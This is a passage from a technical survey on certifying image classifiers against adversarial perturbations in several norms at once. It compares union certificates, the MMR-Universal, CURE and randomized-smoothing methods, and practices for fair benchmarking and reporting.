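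A larger network does not always help with interval training. Kaulen and colleagues compared five network sizes on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide version did very well overall, but for SABR the standard size produced more than half of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy, especially those with high certified accuracy. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

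## Certifying one model in several norms at once

The leading certificates in l1, l2 and l∞ belong to different networks, each trained or built for its own norm. Defending against an attacker who can choose among the three kinds of change requires one network with certificates against all of them. The network's union certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate in all three balls. This share cannot exceed the lowest of the three single-norm scores, and it falls below that score if some images with a certificate in the lowest-scoring norm lack one in another.

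### Successful attacks on 4.8%, certificates for none

Croce and Hein measured union robustness on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They trained small convolutional networks in eleven ways, including ordinary training, training on attacked images and Wong and Kolter's method. The radii were:

| Test set | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
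| Traffic signs | 3 | 0.2 | 4/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.1 | 2/255 |

They computed a lower and an upper bound on the union error for the first thousand test images of each set. The lower bound is the share of images on which an attack succeeded in at least one norm. The upper bound is the share missing at least one of the three certificates. Misclassified images count towards both.

The MNIST network that Wong and Kolter's method had trained for l∞ gave these results:

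| | l1 | l2 | l∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error under attack | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Misclassified or without a certificate | 100% | 100% | 4.4% | 100% |

Attacks succeeded on 4.8% of the images, but 100% lacked a union certificate. The gap between these two figures comes entirely from l1 and l2. As with this network's missing l2 certificates, the 100% reflects the limits of the proof and doesn't measure how robust the network is.

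The weights may explain why the proof failed. Croce and Hein note that verifiers of this kind depend mostly on how many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the ball. Training for l∞ keeps the sum of a unit's absolute weights small but allows one large weight. If a first-layer unit has a weight of 1 on a single pixel, its input can move by 0.1 in the l∞ ball, 0.3 in the l2 ball and 1 in the l1 ball. If it has a weight of 1 on each of 16 pixels, its input can move by 1.6, 1.2 and 1. A network with concentrated weights can therefore have few ReLUs that switch within the l∞ ball and a great many that switch within the l1 ball.

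The same verifier can prove l1 certificates at the same radius for some networks. On Fashion-MNIST, only 19.8% of images lacked an l1 certificate for the network trained for l2 with Wong and Kolter's method. The failure on MNIST therefore comes from the combination of network and verifier.

Croce and Hein also examined successful l2 attacks of radius 0.3 on a normally trained MNIST network. All of them stayed inside the l∞ ball of radius 0.1, so protection in l∞ might also help in l2. This overlap depends on the radius, because when Jiang and colleagues repeated the check with an l2 radius of 0.5, about 99% of the l2 attacks fell outside the l∞ ball.

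### What certificates in l1 and l∞ imply for l2

Suppose a classifier has certificates at radius ε1 in l1 and ε∞ in l∞. A change that escapes both balls must move at least one value by more than ε∞, and its changes must total more than ε1. The shortest such change in l2 puts ε∞ on one value and spreads the rest of the total evenly over the others. The two certificates therefore guarantee

l2 radius from the union = √(ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)² / (d − 1)).

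For CIFAR-10, with ε1 = 2, ε∞ = 2/255 and d = 3,072, the l1 and l∞ certificates together guarantee an l2 radius of √(0.0000615 + 0.0012923) = 0.037. The smallest change that escapes both certificates moves one value by two brightness steps and every other value by a sixth of a step. As at the customary radii, the combined guarantee is barely larger than that of the l1 certificate alone, which is 0.036.

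A linear classifier gets a larger guarantee. Its boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, every straight line between them does too. These lines fill the convex hull of the two balls. Croce and Hein prove that the largest l2 ball inside the hull has radius

ε1 / √(ε1/ε∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. In the CIFAR-10 case ε1/ε∞ is exactly 255, so α is zero and the formula reduces to √(ε1 · ε∞) = 0.125. That is 3.4 times the radius from the union. The nearest escape now moves 255 values by two brightness steps each, which reaches the surface of both balls at once.

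The radius from the union shrinks as the number of input values grows, while the radius from the hull stays the same. At the most favourable ratio of ε1 to ε∞, the hull's radius is about 3.8 times as large as the union's for MNIST and 5.3 times for CIFAR-10. Only the hull covers the l2 radius of 0.1 that Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10.

A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so the theorem needs a further condition. If no border of the linear region and no decision plane cuts either ball, none cuts their convex hull, and the larger radius holds. Certificates from a verifier that looks beyond the linear region do not meet this condition. The decision boundary could then bend inward between the two balls, and the certificates would guarantee only a radius of 0.037.

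Networks seem to behave much as the linear theorem predicts. In 2022 Croce and Hein trained CIFAR-10 networks against l1 and l∞ attacks with several pairs of radii, from 6 and 16/255 to 24 and 4/255. The hull's l2 radius was about 0.62 for every pair, while the union's ranged from about 0.13 to over 0.4. The networks were similarly robust to l2 attacks, as the hull's radius predicts. Because robustness was measured with attacks, the results support the rule of thumb but don't certify the networks.

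### MMR-Universal

Croce and Hein used the theorem to design a training method, MMR-Universal, which enforces robustness in l1 and l∞ and lets l2 follow. It adds a penalty to the usual classification loss. For each training image, the method

1. calculates the l1 and l∞ distances to the borders of the image's linear region and to the decision planes, using the dual-norm formulas
2. selects the nearest borders, a number that falls during training from 20% to 5% of the hidden units, and all the decision planes
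3. adds a penalty of 1 − distance/γ whenever a distance is below a target γ, which is usually one to two times the test radius
4. averages the penalties, with separate weights for l1 and l∞.

The penalty pushes the borders away from the image, so fewer ReLUs switch inside the balls and ordinary verifiers succeed more often. Croce and Hein computed the reported certificates with such verifiers, not with the theorem itself. The next table gives the error under attack, followed by the share of images without a union certificate:

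| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in all three norms | 4.9% / 100% | 29.6% / 100% | 45.2% / 100% | 57.1% / 100% |
| Wong and Kolter, l∞ | 4.8% / 100% | 43.6% / 100% | 87.8% / 100% | 51.9% / 100% |
| Wong and Kolter, l2 | 10.3% / 100% | 66.7% / 86.8% | 57.6% / 100% | 54.0% / 100% |
| Wider regions, l2 only | 78.6% / 99.9% | 95.8% / 100% | 62.6% / 80.9% | 72.9% / 98.0% |
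| MMR-Universal | 12.4% / 20.8% | 43.5% / 52.9% | 51.6% / 52.4% | 63.8% / 64.6% |

On CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal left 64.6% of images without a union certificate, while the other ten methods left 98% to 100%. Attacks on the MMR-Universal model succeeded on 63.8% of images, so a tighter proof could certify at most another 0.8% of them.

On traffic signs, MMR-Universal is provably more robust than nine of its ten rivals, because their error rates under attack exceed 52.4%, the share of images for which MMR-Universal has no certificate. On CIFAR-10, eight of the ten had a lower error under attack than MMR-Universal. Any of these eight could be more robust, but the verifiers used cannot prove it. MMR-Universal also had the highest error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 47.0%.

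### CURE

Jiang, Cheung and Singh's framework, CURE, extends the small-box method SABR from l∞ to two norms. Training proceeds as follows:

1. For each image, a gradient attack searches the l∞ ball for a damaging change, and another does the same for l2.
2. CURE places a small box around each attacked image. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255, the l∞ box has a half-width of 70% of the radius. The l2 box has a half-width of only 0.001% of the radius, so it is almost a single point.
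3. Interval bounds for each box give one loss for l∞ and one for l2.
4. CURE-Joint adds the two losses, and CURE-Max takes the larger one. CURE-Random attacks half the batch in each norm, which saves about a third of the training time.
5. CURE-Scratch starts from CURE-Max and adds bound alignment. For images that the interval bounds already certify in one norm, it penalises differences between the classes' bounds in l2 and in l∞.
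6. Once the radii have reached their full size, CURE-Scratch also trains a copy of the network normally for one epoch at a time. It mixes in the copy's update for every layer where the two updates point in similar directions.

CURE-Finetune starts with a network trained for l∞ and applies bound alignment for a fifth as many epochs. No version of CURE trains against l1 perturbations.

Jiang and colleagues certified a thousand CIFAR-10 images with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. These are the scores at l∞ radius 8/255, l2 radius 0.5 and l1 radius 1.0:

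| Training | Clean accuracy | l1 | l2 | l∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 51.8% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 36.3% | 3.5% |
| l2 only | 78.6% | 75.8% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Joint | 51.3% | 38.6% | 34.0% | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| CURE-Max | 51.5% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 33.9% | 16.8% |
| CURE-Random | 53.0% | 34.6% | 28.0% | 28.9% | 24.0% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 32.0% | 28.1% | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 34.8% | 30.8% | 30.2% | 29.3% |

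CURE-Finetune has the highest union certified accuracy, 29.3%, but classifies only 40.2% of unaltered images correctly. CURE-Scratch's union certified accuracy is three points lower, but its accuracy on unaltered images is more than nine points higher, so many users would probably prefer it.

For most of the networks, the union score is close to the lowest single-norm score. CURE-Finetune's union score is only 0.9 points below its l∞ score, so nearly every image it certifies in l∞ is also certified in l2 and l1. Raising the lowest single-norm score is therefore the main way to raise the union score.

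### Why the l1 score can exceed the l2 score

Six of the seven networks have more l1 certificates than l2 certificates. This is possible because neither the l1 ball of radius 1.0 nor the l2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the other. For a linear classifier with weights w, a certificate at l1 radius 1.0 requires a margin of at least ‖w‖∞, while one at l2 radius 0.5 requires a margin of at least half of ‖w‖2. The l1 condition is harder to meet only if one squared weight is more than a quarter of the sum of all the squared weights.

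Few classifiers concentrate so much weight on one value. For weights in a random direction on CIFAR-10, the l1 distance to the boundary is about 14 times the l2 distance, so an input needs an l2 distance of only about 0.07 to withstand an l1 change of 1.0. An l1 radius of 1.0 is also small compared with the radius of 12 usually used for attacks. The l2-trained network's l1 score of 75.8% is therefore close to its clean accuracy of 78.6%.

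The l∞-trained network reverses the order, with 6.0% in l2 and 3.8% in l1. Training for l∞ favours a few large weights, which an l1 attacker can exploit. Looser l1 proofs could also explain the pattern.

It is not entirely clear how Jiang and colleagues obtained the l1 certificates. The main text of their paper mentions α,β-CROWN only for l2 and l∞, but an appendix describes using it for all three norms. They acknowledge that l1 verification gives looser bounds, takes more computation and has less mature software. If they followed the appendix, the l1 scores are valid lower bounds on robustness, but the comparison includes no l1 attacks to show how much higher the true robustness might be.

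### Model, training loss or verifier

Jiang and colleagues call the pattern in their table a robustness trade-off between norms. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier has such a trade-off on some data, but a low certified score can also come from the training loss or the verifier.

Attacks give a rough measure of the model's share. Croce and Hein's 2022 experiments used the same CIFAR-10 radii in l∞ and l2, though a much larger one of 12 in l1. Their networks had these accuracies under attack:

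| Training attacks | Clean accuracy | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| l1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Strongest of the three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |

Networks trained against all three attacks scored 2.4 points lower in l∞, 2.7 lower in l2 and 10.9 lower in l1 than networks trained for each norm alone. The conflict between l∞ and l2 is therefore small in these models.

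Certified training shows a much larger conflict. Compared with the single-norm networks, CURE-Scratch loses 2.1 points in l∞ but 28.4 in l2. Its clean accuracy is also 29.1 points below the l2-trained network's, and the network trained only for l∞ is only slightly more accurate. Most of the l2 loss is probably accuracy that a network gives up to become provable at l∞ radius 8/255. The comparison is approximate because the architectures differ.

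The l2-trained networks' poor l∞ certificates seem to be due to both the model and the proof. Croce and Hein's l2-trained network kept 27.3% accuracy under l∞ attack, compared with 48.1% for the network trained for l∞, so part of the weakness lies in the model. But Jiang and colleagues could certify 0.0% of images for their l2-trained network, so the proof may have missed much of the robustness that remained.

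More recent attacks confirm that models trained for one norm are weak in others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Their worst-case accuracy across several norms averaged 23.5 points below their accuracy in l∞ alone, and the l∞-trained models were consistently weakest against l1 attacks.

Croce and Hein's brief retraining with alternating l1 and l∞ attacks reversed much of this weakness in one CIFAR-10 network. In a much larger one, it raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered l∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, a single epoch of this retraining raised an l∞-trained network's accuracy under l1 attacks of radius 255 from 0.0% to 24.0%, while its l∞ accuracy fell only from 29.8% to 27.3%.

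*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mixture of expert networks instead of training a single network. It reports 18.2% union accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, it reaches 39.7% against 37.5%. These accuracies were also measured under attack, so they are upper limits on union robustness, not certificates.

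With the architecture and verifier unchanged, adding bound alignment to CURE-Max's training loss raised the l2 score from 19.5% to 25.4% and the union score from 16.8% to 23.6%, while the l∞ score fell by 0.1 points. Mixing in normal training raised the union score by another 2.7 points.

Training a network on attacks in a second norm is not enough to produce certificates in that norm. Croce and Hein trained one MNIST network to have wider linear regions in l1 and to resist l∞ attacks, and another to have wider linear regions in l∞ and to resist l1 attacks. Attacks in any of the three norms succeeded on only 9.4% of images for the first network and 5.6% for the second. But the first network had no certificates in l∞, and the second had none in l1 or l2.

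CURE's l2 training uses an almost point-sized box, so its loss is very close to the loss on an attacked image. Even so, Jiang and colleagues report that it certified 56.6% of CIFAR-10 images at l2 radius 0.5, compared with 10.2% for ordinary training on l2 attacks. Other parts of the method, such as its weight initialisation and penalty on large weights, may account for much of the difference. The same CURE network also scored higher than the Lipschitz network from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, which scored 52.2%, but CURE needed a separate verifier.

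The choice of verifier can affect how many images are certified. With MMR-Universal training, a larger MNIST network had a lower error under attack than the smaller one (8.8% against 12.4%), but the share of images without a union certificate rose from 20.8% to 48.8%. Croce and Hein did not use the mixed-integer verifier on the larger network because it takes more computation as networks grow, and this weakened the l∞ certificates. In l1, where they used the same verifier for both networks, the share without a certificate fell from 20.8% to 11.2%.

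The conflict also depends on the radii. At 2/255 in l∞, 0.25 in l2 and 0.5 in l1, Jiang and colleagues' l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network was certified on 60.3%, 67.3% and 75.9% of images, and its union score was 60.3%. CURE-Scratch reached 61.2%, 0.9 percentage points more. The shape of the balls doesn't explain why the conflict disappears at these smaller radii. The l2 radius of 0.25 is 57% of the radius needed to cover the l∞ ball, compared with only 29% for the l2 radius of 0.5 and the larger l∞ ball. By that measure, the l2 requirement is harder relative to l∞ at the smaller radii.

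On MNIST, the l∞-trained network had a union certified accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 0% for the older l∞-trained network. The l1 and l∞ radii were the same as in Croce and Hein's experiment, but the l2 radius was larger, at 0.5. Both the training and the verifier had changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement, but training for l∞ does not by itself rule out union certificates. CURE-Scratch reached 97.5%, compared with 79.2% for MMR-Universal at the smaller l2 radius.

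Training for two norms sometimes improves both. Compared with training for l∞ alone, CURE-Scratch raised the l∞ score on CIFAR-100 from 26.4% to 30.6%, the l2 score from 16.0% to 31.4%, and the union score from 14.8% to 30.4%, at the same small radii. On TinyImageNet, CURE-Random raised the l∞ score from 19.4% to 25.9% and the union score from 12.9% to 23.5%, but that test used only 170 images, so each image counts for 0.6 percentage points.

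Networks trained for l2 are more consistently weak in l∞. Their l∞ scores were between 0.0% and 5.8% in all six of these comparisons, including those at small radii.

### One smoothed classifier in three norms

Researchers have also extended randomized smoothing to several norms. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues propose a common framework for designing noise against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They report better certificates than earlier methods, using noise distributions suited to each norm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) draws on the l2 certificate for Gaussian noise and the l1 certificate for uniform noise.

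Smoothing the same base classifier with Gaussian noise and with uniform noise produces two different smoothed classifiers, so an l2 certificate for the first and an l1 certificate for the second do not guarantee a single answer throughout both balls. A system could return a class only when the two classifiers agree, and abstain otherwise. An attacker might then force it to abstain, but no change within either ball could make it return a different class.

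Gaussian noise is the natural choice for a single fixed noise distribution, because uniform noise certifies almost nothing in l2 and l∞. A large enough l2 certificate also certifies the union of the l1, l2 and l∞ balls. For the CIFAR-10 radii at which CURE-Finetune scored 29.3%, an l2 radius of 1.74 covers all three balls. By 2021, Gaussian smoothing had reached 25.2% certified accuracy at that radius and 52.3% clean accuracy, without being trained for several norms. CURE-Scratch is only 1.1 points higher, at 26.3%, and has slightly lower clean accuracy.

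Smoothing's certificates are probabilistic, unlike CURE's. Jiang and colleagues also object that smoothing takes too much computation to be practical, though their own certificates need a verifier that can also be slow.

Using an l2 certificate to cover l1 perturbations works only while the l1 radius is small. At the usual l1 radius of 12, even the bound that uses the limits on pixel values requires a certified l2 radius of √12, or about 3.5. At that radius, the smoothing methods of 2021 did no better than guessing.

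## How to compare certificates across norms fairly

Gaussian smoothing and CURE-Scratch have almost the same union certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they differ in model, proof, training and computing time. Their near-tie doesn't show which proof is tighter or which training method is better. Such questions need comparisons of their own:

| Question | Keep the same | Change | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
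| Which certifier is tighter? | Model, images, norm and radius | Certifier | Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack |
| Which training method gives the better certified model in one norm? | Norm, radius, data and tuning effort | Training method | Clean and certified accuracy |
| Which model is safer against several kinds of change? | Images and the radius in each norm | Finished model | Union certified accuracy beside union accuracy under attack |

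### One model, two certifiers

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi et al., 2026) compares two incomplete verifiers on the same MNIST network in l∞. A fast verifier based on linear programming certified 14% of the images. A slower one based on semidefinite programming, which usually gives tighter bounds, certified 22%. At most 48% of the images could be robust.

One valid proof is enough, so an image counts as certified if either verifier succeeds. Certified accuracy was 36% by this count. The combination also took less time than the slow verifier alone, 72 minutes instead of 156, because the slow verifier ran only on images that the fast one failed to certify.

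The two verifiers seem to have certified no image in common, since 14 and 22 add up to 36. If the slow verifier were simply tighter, it would also have certified every image the fast one did. Maleki and colleagues explain that the slow verifier often failed to converge, so its score partly reflects trouble with the solver. The network was also trained with a different semidefinite method from the one that certified it, and networks tend to suit the bound used in their training. A fair comparison therefore needs several networks, including some whose training favoured neither certifier.

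Smoothing rarely fits into such a comparison because it certifies a different classifier than linear relaxation does, even when both use the same weights. Smoothing certifies the vote over noisy copies of the input, while linear relaxation certifies the base network.

A comparison of training methods can use the certifier that suits each network best, provided the time limits are similar. Extra training data would distort this comparison but not one between finished models, because someone choosing between two models wants the safer one, whatever made it safer.

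### Pixel values, image size and test images

A radius depends on the scale of the pixel values. An l2 radius of 0.5 for values between 0 and 1 becomes 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 127.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Converting between scales is easy if a paper states which one it uses. It is harder if the program divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, because an l2 ball in the new units is then an ellipsoid in the old ones. Multiplying the new radius by the smallest of the three standard deviations gives a safe radius in the original units.

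Image size affects each norm differently. Suppose a system averages each two-by-two block of a photograph and classifies the smaller image. Averaging can shrink an attacker's changes to the original photograph, so a certificate for the small image covers four times its radius on the photograph in l1, twice its radius in l2, and only the same radius in l∞. Reports of an l1 or l2 radius should therefore state the image size at which the attacker acts.

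The choice of test images adds random error. The standard error of certified accuracy is up to 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 images and up to 0.5 on 10,000. Comparing two methods on the same images removes much of this error, because certified models tend to fail on the same ones. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of l∞ training methods, tested six MNIST networks on 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 452 of the images, none of the six networks had a certificate. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been practically no such images.

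Suppose method X certifies 32% of 1,000 images and method Y certifies 30%. If they used different images, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points and could easily be chance. If they used the same images, and X alone certified 30 images while Y alone certified 10, the standard error is only 0.6 points, so the two-point lead is more than three standard errors.

### Clean accuracy, extra data and computing time

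A classifier that always answers "cat" never changes its answer, so it has a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 at any radius in any norm. Comparisons should therefore report clean accuracy alongside certified accuracy, and a certified accuracy close to 10% is little better than this classifier's.

The average certified radius, a common summary in work on smoothing, hides this problem. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant classifier can make this average arbitrarily large, given enough votes. Of ten papers in its survey that trained their own base model and claimed the best results, seven based that claim on this average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

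Small gains on easy images can also raise the average radius a lot. Raising the label probability ρ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the training method CAT-RS has a larger average radius than ordinary training on noisy images (0.757 compared with 0.562), but it classifies fewer unaltered images correctly (62.3% compared with 68.7%).

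Yang and colleagues measured how extra data affected their l1 certificates. For CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise and stability training, adding unlabelled images or pretraining on downsampled ImageNet photographs each raised certified accuracy from 70% to 74% at radius 0.5. At radius 2.0, each gained only one point. At radius 4.0, the unlabelled images gained three points and pretraining gained five. A lead of a few points may therefore come from extra data, and the size of this effect depends on the radius.

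A longer time limit lets branch and bound certify more images, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same limit or reports the computing time per image beside the score.

### Votes and noise levels

The limit that the number of votes sets on a smoothing certificate matters much more for some kinds of noise than for others. With σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.1%, unanimous votes give these l1 radii:

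| Noise | 1,000 votes | 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Laplace | 1.51 | 3.14 |

Cutting the votes to 1,000 barely affects uniform noise but halves the largest Laplace radius. Because the best l1 smoothing uses uniform noise and l2 smoothing uses Gaussian noise, using few votes can make a method look weaker in l2 than in l1. The failure probability matters less. With 100,000 votes, dividing it by 100 reduces the largest Gaussian radius only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

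Sun and colleagues show that the number of votes can reverse a ranking by average radius. Their example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the same class, and the other has a label probability of 0.9 for the correct class on every image.

| Votes | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, ρ = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
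| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 votes the constant classifier always leads, although it gets half the images wrong.

The noise level σ creates a different problem when researchers report the best network at each radius. For CAT-RS on CIFAR-10, the scores that Sun and colleagues list combine as follows:

| Network | l2 radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
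| σ = 0.25 | 76.3% | 58.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| Best at each radius | 76.3% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |

No single network achieves all the scores in the bottom row. The one that scores 76.3% at radius 0 has no certificates at radius 1.0, and the one that scores 19.3% at radius 2.0 correctly classifies fewer than half of the unaltered images.

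Sun and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting the best score at each radius, as long as the number of votes and the failure probability are fixed. Researchers who study deterministic certificates do much the same when they train a separate network for each radius. This practice is reasonable for comparing training methods but misleading for comparing finished models, because a user has to choose one σ. It would also invalidate a union score, since an l2 certificate for one network and an l∞ certificate for another do not guarantee that either network is robust in both norms.

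If the number of votes varies, they recommend reporting how ρ is distributed over the test images. A method is better for any number of votes if it has more images with ρ above every threshold from 0.5 to 1. This comparison works only between methods that use the same kind of noise and the same σ, because the same ρ gives different radii under uniform and Gaussian noise.

### Ways to match radii

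To compare scores in different norms, one must also decide which radii belong together. For an l∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, four rules give very different answers:

| Rule | l2 radius | l1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | 0.5 | 12 |
| Inclusion: the smallest ball that contains the l∞ ball | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Equal volume | 0.84 | 35.5 |
| Equal success of an attack on a linear classifier with random weights | about 1.4 | about 21 |

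Custom makes new results comparable with old ones, and it stops researchers from picking the radii that flatter their method. However, customary radii need not be equally demanding. Croce and Hein describe how they chose theirs in 2019. For l∞ and l2 they followed earlier papers, including Wong and Kolter's. They then set the l1 radius so that √(ε1 · ε∞), roughly the l2 radius at which their convex-hull theorem predicts robustness, was slightly above the l2 radius they wanted:

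- for MNIST, 0.316 against 0.3
- for traffic signs, 0.217 against 0.2
- for CIFAR-10, 0.125 against 0.1.

A network robust in l1 and l∞ should therefore pass the l2 test, which suited a training method built on the same theorem. The later CIFAR-10 radii of 12 (l1), 0.5 (l2) and 8/255 (l∞) also fit the pattern, since √(12 × 8/255) is about 0.61, though this may be a coincidence.

A comparison across norms is a proof only if it relies on one norm's ball containing the other's. The l2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the l∞ ball of radius 8/255. If one network's certified accuracy at that l2 radius is higher than another's accuracy under attack at that l∞ radius, the first network is therefore also more robust in l∞. But the l2 ball also contains many changes outside the l∞ ball, so a network that fails at the l2 radius may still be robust in l∞.

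Equal volume treats the norms symmetrically and needs no reference model. Its weakness is that attackers do not pick their changes at random.

Matching by attack success means choosing radii at which an attack fools a reference model equally often. The matched radii depend on the reference model. An l∞ radius of 8/255 matches an l2 radius of 1.74 for classifier A, which weights all pixel values equally, but 0.031 for classifier B, which uses only one pixel value. If the reference is a neural network, a weak attack in one norm would make the network look more robust in that norm than it is.

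A radius has practical meaning when it reflects the needs of the application. Rounding pixel values to the nearest of 256 levels changes each by at most half a step, which is an l∞ limit of 0.5/255. Four faulty pixels in a colour image can change twelve values by up to 1 each, so an l1 radius of 12 covers them. The network-traffic study mentioned earlier used a similar limit, allowing each feature to shift by up to 0.05. Few applications have such clear limits, though, and a radius chosen for one is little guide to another. Rotation and lighting changes may not fit any of the three balls well.

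For a benchmark, the most useful compromise is to report certified accuracy at several radii in each norm, including the customary radius, so that readers can apply their own rule for comparing norms. For a product, the radii should be based on the application. In both cases, researchers should choose the radii before seeing the results.

### Native and converted certificates

A low converted score can come from a fragile model, a loose proof or the conversion itself. A native certificate for the same model and norm helps distinguish these causes. Conversion explains little of why CROWN's CIFAR-10 network has a small l∞ radius, but almost all of why classifier B does.

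Papers should label every converted score, name the original norm and state the inequality used, because accounting for the limits on pixel values can double the converted l1 radius or more. If no native certificate is available, accuracy under attack in the target norm shows how much the converted score could understate robustness.

### Averages and union scores

Averaging certified accuracy over norms can hide a complete failure under one of them. The CIFAR-10 network that Jiang and colleagues trained only for l2 averages 44.1% over l1, l2 and l∞, while CURE-Finetune averages 31.9%. But the l2-trained network has no l∞ certificates, so its union certified accuracy, which measures robustness to an attacker who can choose any of the three norms, is 0%, compared with 29.3% for CURE-Finetune.

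The separate scores don't determine the union score either, so researchers have to count it image by image. Jiang and colleagues describe two extremes for a pair of norms. If every image that fails in the easier norm also fails in the harder one, the union score equals the harder norm's score. If each image fails in exactly one norm, the union score is zero, even when both separate scores are 50%. With three norms and scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, the union score can be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

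Union certified accuracy is the right measure when one finished model faces an attacker who can use any of the norms, and the radii describe real threats. It is a poor measure of a proof technique, because failure in one norm hides good performance in the others. It also depends heavily on the radii. If one ball is much harder to certify than the others, the union score will be close to the score in that norm alone. Reports should therefore also give the score for each norm.

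A union certificate also leaves out mixed attacks. An attacker who uses half of the l1 limit on a few pixels and half of the l∞ limit on all of them may produce a perturbation outside both balls. If such attacks matter, they need a separate certificate.

### Unequal tuning and its effect on rankings

Even within one norm, many published rankings compare methods that received unequal effort. Li and colleagues provided the first broad benchmark, which covered more than twenty approaches on a common platform. By 2024 Mao and colleagues considered it outdated because its best certified accuracy at l∞ radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10 was 51%, while newer methods had passed 62%.

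Mao and colleagues found that papers often copied their rivals' scores, although the verifiers and time limits differed. Settings were poorly tuned, and some programs handled batch normalisation wrongly. This step rescales values inside the network using statistics from a batch of images, and some programs used statistics from only part of the batch or changed them before the training step was complete. After correcting these errors and retuning every method, they obtained the following certified accuracies on TinyImageNet at l∞ radius 1/255:

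| Training method | Published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 26.09% | 27.73% |
| STAPS | 22.16% | 22.31% |
| TAPS | 20.82% | 21.58% |
| SABR | 20.46% | 20.96% |
| CROWN-IBP | 17.93% | 22.14% |
| Plain interval training | 17.87% | 19.82% |

TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and attacks for the rest. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that adds linear relaxation to interval bounds, gained more than four points and moved from fifth place to third.

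On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best method's lead over plain interval training shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five of the six methods scored within 0.3 points of each other. Retuning did not always help, since CROWN-IBP's score at 8/255 fell from 33.38% to 32.59%.

Kaulen and colleagues object to judging each method by a single network. Some researchers tune for certified accuracy, others for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and most don't disclose their goal. The 2026 study instead compares each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network of that method beats on both clean and certified accuracy. Every method had the same budget of 300 settings per benchmark.

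At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this search raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by nearly six points over the best published results. SABR gained more than a point in both clean and certified accuracy. SABR had the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin, so the better choice between them depends on which accuracy matters more to the user. At 8/255, the combined front contained networks from all four methods. Plain interval training and CROWN-IBP led at higher clean accuracies, while SABR and MTL-IBP led at higher certified accuracies.

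Reducing the number of settings damaged the fronts much more than reducing the verification time, so researchers with limited computing time should spend it on tuning. The study tuned on test images, which inflates its scores, but because the methods had equal budgets, the comparison between them should be more reliable than the absolute scores.

Both benchmarks cover only l∞. Mao and colleagues suspect similar problems in smoothing, where papers differ in network design, training, settings and noise. If retuning can add four points within one norm, a four-point gap between a well-tuned l∞ method and a lightly tuned l1 method is weak evidence about the norms.

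### A reporting template

The following template covers the main sources of distortion. It is filled in for two invented methods, P and Q, on CIFAR-10:

| Item | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Training norm | l∞ | l2 |
| Certifier | Linear relaxation with branch and bound | Gaussian smoothing, one network, σ = 0.5 |
| Guarantee | Deterministic | 100,000 votes, failure probability 0.1% |
| Time per image | At most 100 seconds | 15 seconds |
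| Input | 32 by 32 pixels, values from 0 to 1 | Same |
| Extra data | None | None |
| Tuning | 100 settings, validation images | Same |
| Test images | First 1,000 | Same |
| Choice of radii | Made in advance, no ball inside another | Same |
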